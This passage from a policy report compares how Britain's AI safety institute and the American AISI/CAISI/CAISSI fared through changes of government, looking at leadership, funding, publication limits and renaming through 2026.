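| Competitive pay | Researchers stay through months of uncertainty | Researchers staying for far less than they could earn elsewhere |
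| A chair from outside the civil service | Someone with standing in the industry can argue for the institute with each new minister | Ministers ignoring the chair's advice |
| Agreement between the parties | An incoming government has no wish to close the institute | Governments cancelling other projects that both parties wanted |
| A national-security purpose | Every government wants warning of weapons and cyber attacks | A similar body with the same purpose losing its leaders or influence |
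| Usefulness to companies | Developers keep sharing models and may defend the institute | Ministers sidelining a body that companies support |
| Luck in who became minister | The decisions happened to fall to people who valued the work | Many ministers with different priorities all keeping it |

These explanations overlap. For example, a minister who values the institute is more likely to give it a long budget and keep its chair. Some explanations are also much easier to check than others. Researchers can check whether the institute had a multi-year budget on a given date, but not what would have happened with a different technology secretary in July 2024.

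The nearest comparison is the American institute, which began at about the same time and tested some of the same models. It also went through a change of governing party, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025.

### The American institute under Biden

The US AI Safety Institute, created in 2023, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST specialises in measurement and helps industry write voluntary standards, so the institute had technical colleagues but no power over companies. It was also further from the head of government than its British counterpart, which answered to a technology secretary in the cabinet.

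The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. NIST (2024), in its February announcement of the new leadership, described her as special assistant to the president for economic policy. According to Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, she had also helped write Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the institute existed to carry out. Kelly was much more closely associated with one president and his policy than her British counterpart, Ollie Ilott, was, as he was a civil servant expected to serve whoever won the next election.

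The technical staff had less political backgrounds. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him alongside people appointed to run operations and international work, but lists no outside chair like Ian Hogarth. Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and ran the joint tests with the British in late 2024.

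### What happened after January 2025?

Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office. Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days into his term. She wrote that the institute's mission remained vital, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear.

Revoking the order did not abolish the institute, but two weeks later Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) called it "effectively done for". The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had reported that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary employees and that the institute was "gutted".

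The cuts turned out to be much smaller than predicted in February. In early March, Axios (2025) reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary staff, 42 of them from offices that handle semiconductor funding, so at most 31 could have come from the AI institute. None of the 73 was a technical employee. The February predictions make the American institute's first months under Trump look worse than they were.

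In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he kept the centre in NIST and told it to continue making voluntary agreements with developers. It would focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' models, and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

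Like Peter Kyle, who had renamed the British institute four months earlier, Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and put national security first. He also told CAISI to help American companies and standards prevail abroad, a commercial task that Kyle had not given the British institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI's focus on evaluating models. Its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

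Some senior officials agreed with Carson about resources. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. A year after Trump's return, the American institute had a new name and a narrower purpose, but it was still testing models and had a supporter in the White House.

### Three heads in four months

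CAISI's position became much less stable in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and replaced him within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from a Commerce official, who said the department had decided to choose someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork and induction.

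If the Post was right, the White House rejected Burns for the kind of experience the British institute advertises to attract recruits. Britain had let Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sell his stake and stay on as chair. But Anthropic was in dispute with the Trump administration, so the decision may reflect the administration's view of that company more than its view of AI researchers in general.

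Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the department confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that the department gave no reason for the resignation. Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while keeping his existing job.

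The British institute also changed directors that summer, but Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had both worked on creating it. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

CAISI had also become less open. In May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Republican Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports of that order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). OpenAI wanted policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

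By July, Transformer considered CAISI "sidelined" but not under threat. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the US government restricted them, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Trump's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, business leaders and other advisers argued over what to do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on their latest models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none that CAISI had found.

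CAISI's technical work nevertheless continued. Christiano, appointed under Biden, was still head of AI safety, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it always had. The American institute also survived a change of party, but it lost stable leadership, its freedom to publish and much of its influence, all of which the British institute kept.

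### A third name

The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the name.

The centre's new name probably came from an order that Trump signed on 29 September. In the order, quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump declared "a new era of Super Intelligence", and RedState reports that he required officials to use the term. NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI by the next day. The centre must have taken its new name between then and early November.

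This renaming changed even less than the one in 2025. CAISSI has the same six tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces a few references to a NIST laboratory. The British name of February 2025 showed the public which risks ministers wanted the institute to study, whereas the American one mainly reflects the president's vocabulary.

The change in who the centre answers to may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others hoped that closeness to Trump would bring the centre prominence and money.

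Burnham had moved the British institute closer to himself a few months earlier, so the same hopes and fears apply to it. But he made the move public, while CAISI's new arrangement is informal and the administration had already restricted what CAISI could publish.

The restriction is partial. The Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", yet NIST's page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. By mid-November, a NIST news list also included CAISSI guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The centre seems to have stopped publishing test results for American models, which are also the ones it can see before release.

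### How large is the gap in money?

The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts it at just over a sixth. Both ratios are right because they compare different things.

Congress provided the $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. This raises the total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to IFP, an American think tank. The loan was for a narrower purpose, mainly developing tools and good practice so that the government could use AI safely, but IFP counts it because the work overlaps with CAISI's.

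The British institute had £66 million in 2025–26 and a planned £60 million a year afterwards. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report carried by The Indian Express (£360 million to about $480 million), these come to $88 million and $80 million. Dividing $80 million by $10 million gives the Associated Press's ratio of eight, and dividing $88 million by $15 million gives 5.9, Transformer's "almost six".

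Neither ratio includes the extra £120 million that British ministers announced in October 2026. The American figure also leaves out some relevant spending. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does its own AI work, and CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, so secret testing by defence and intelligence agencies would come from other budgets. The British institute is certainly better funded than the American one, but that does not establish that the British government as a whole spends more on testing AI.

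American politicians have discussed closing the gap. Trump's 2027 budget request included $27 million for the centre, and a bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $20 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million to do everything assigned to it in Trump's AI plan, which is almost exactly what Britain spends. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

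### Both institutes side by side

| Feature | British institute | American institute | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts | Technical staff and most directors are civil servants | Technical staff largely stayed; first director closely tied to Biden | Yes, at the top |
| Multi-year money | Four-year plan since June 2025 | Annual funding from Congress, plus a temporary loan | Yes |
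| Competitive pay | Up to £145,000, about $195,000 | Ordinary federal scale reaches $195,200; higher pay possible for senior researchers | Little |
| Outside chair | Hogarth since 2023 | None | Yes |
| Agreement between parties | Labour promised before the election to strengthen it | Support from both parties in Congress, but Trump revoked the order behind it | Yes, between successive leaders |
| National-security purpose | Present from the start, dominant since February 2025 | Dominant since June 2025 | Little |
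| Usefulness to companies | Companies share models and fix faults it finds | Agreements with five leading developers; support from OpenAI | In degree |
| Sympathetic ministers | No minister has tried to close it or stop it publishing | Kratsios wanted more resources; others replaced Burns and stopped publication | Yes |

Five features clearly differ, and any one or combination of them could explain why the American institute fared worse, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. There are also differences outside the table. The American centre sits within a standards agency, and the US government can restrict American companies directly, so its officials have less need of a small testing team's advice.

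Some of the differences may also have caused others. A president who cared more about the American centre might have asked Congress for more money sooner, so its small budget may have been a result of weak support rather than a separate cause of its problems.

The comparison is more useful for the features that the two institutes share. Pay is unlikely to explain the difference, because the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington is almost the same as the British maximum. However, IFP's figure does not show what CAISI's researchers earn. A national-security purpose did not protect the American centre's directors or publications, and may even have encouraged secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was framing AI safety as a national security matter that needs "executive discretion and secrecy". British ministers could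 use the same argument to keep more of their institute's results private.

Being useful to companies helped the British institute keep its access to models, but it seems to offer less protection against politicians. OpenAI's support for CAISI did not restore the centre's freedom to publish.

Both institutes were small, already running and cheap by government standards when new leaders took over. That probably explains their survival better than anything in the table, since closing either would have saved little.

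### Which features were present in Britain each time?

The three British changes provide another test. If the institute survived without a feature, that feature was not necessary, at least on that occasion.

| Feature | July 2024: new party | February 2025: new name | July 2026: department abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-year money | No, only a conditional promise beyond 2024–25 | No | Yes, planned to March 2030 |
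| Pay to match AI companies | No | No | No |
| Outside chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between parties | Yes | Same party in power | Same party in power |
| National-security purpose | One part of a wider remit | Became the main emphasis | Yes |
| Usefulness to companies | First pre-release tests just completed | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathetic minister | Kyle | Kyle | Narayan |

Multi-year funding cannot explain the institute's continuity through the first two changes, because ministers did not announce the four-year budget until June 2025. The budget may have made the 2026 move easier, but it cannot have been decisive, because DSIT also had a four-year research budget and Burnham still abolished the department.

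The institute has never matched what AI companies pay, yet enough of its researchers stayed, so high pay was not necessary for its continuity. Its technical allowance may still have been essential for hiring them, since few would have come for an ordinary civil service salary. Pay probably matters more for the quality of the work than for whether ministers keep the institute.

The institute had permanent posts at every change, which best explains why the research teams stayed together. However, DSIT's staff were permanent too, and the rules protected their jobs but not their department. If a minister closed the institute and moved its researchers elsewhere, the rules would likewise protect only their jobs. A new minister can also remove individual advisers, as Kyle did when he dismissed Nitarshan Rajkumar in 2024.

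Hogarth's role is harder to judge because he has been chair throughout, so there is no British period without him to compare. His job was also the senior one most at risk from an election, and two incoming prime ministers kept him. No one has reported that he talked a minister out of cutting the institute, and his warning about random reorganisations did not save DSIT. The clearest evidence of his value is that he recruited the first researchers in 2023, without whom Labour would have had much less to keep.

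Agreement between the parties mattered only in July 2024, the one time power passed from one party to another. It explains that case well, because Labour's plan for binding rules required people who could test models. It cannot explain how well the institute coped with losing its department two years later.

Luck is the hardest explanation to exclude. Four cabinet ministers have been responsible for the institute since November 2023 (Michelle Donelan, Kyle, Liz Kendall and Louise Haigh), under three prime ministers, and all of them kept it. That makes pure chance less likely, although the four decisions were not independent, because the last three ministers belonged to a party that had already promised to strengthen the institute. Chance may have mattered more for the institute's influence than for its survival. Burnham took office just as AI-assisted cyber attacks were becoming a national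 problem, and he had an AI minister who already knew the institute's work.

### Has Britain had a hard test?

A sceptic of these explanations could say that the institute survived simply because nobody with the power to close it ever wanted to. No British government has come to power believing that the institute should not exist. Labour wanted it to have more power, and Burnham came from the same party as the prime minister he replaced.

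The American history strengthens this objection. Trump began by revoking the order that the American institute existed to carry out, and his commerce secretary associated earlier standards with censorship. A British prime minister with similar views could use the features that have made the British institute easy to keep against it. Its staff are used to following ministers' priorities, its budget is only a plan, and no Act of Parliament protects it.

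Public bodies and projects can end even when no one opposes their purpose. Labour wanted more public computing power in 2024, just as the Conservatives had, but it shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer while looking for savings. The San Francisco office also stalled, although no minister argued that Britain should avoid American researchers. The institute survived the same search for savings, under a technology secretary whose main interest was economic growth, and later survived the loss of its department. Those events tested whether it could withstand neglect and disruption, but its low cost made the first test easier.

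The reply does not extend to a government that dislikes what the institute finds. Even in the United States, a hostile administration kept the centre open, but it replaced a director within days and stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. A similar test in Britain would be whether the institute could publish a finding that the prime minister wanted to keep quiet. The institute's letter of November 2026 does not show whether it could, because Burnham asked for the letter to be published.

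Britain came closest in February 2025, when Kyle ruled out work on bias. The institute did not resist publicly, but the episode shows only that a minister could remove a subject the institute had already lost interest in.
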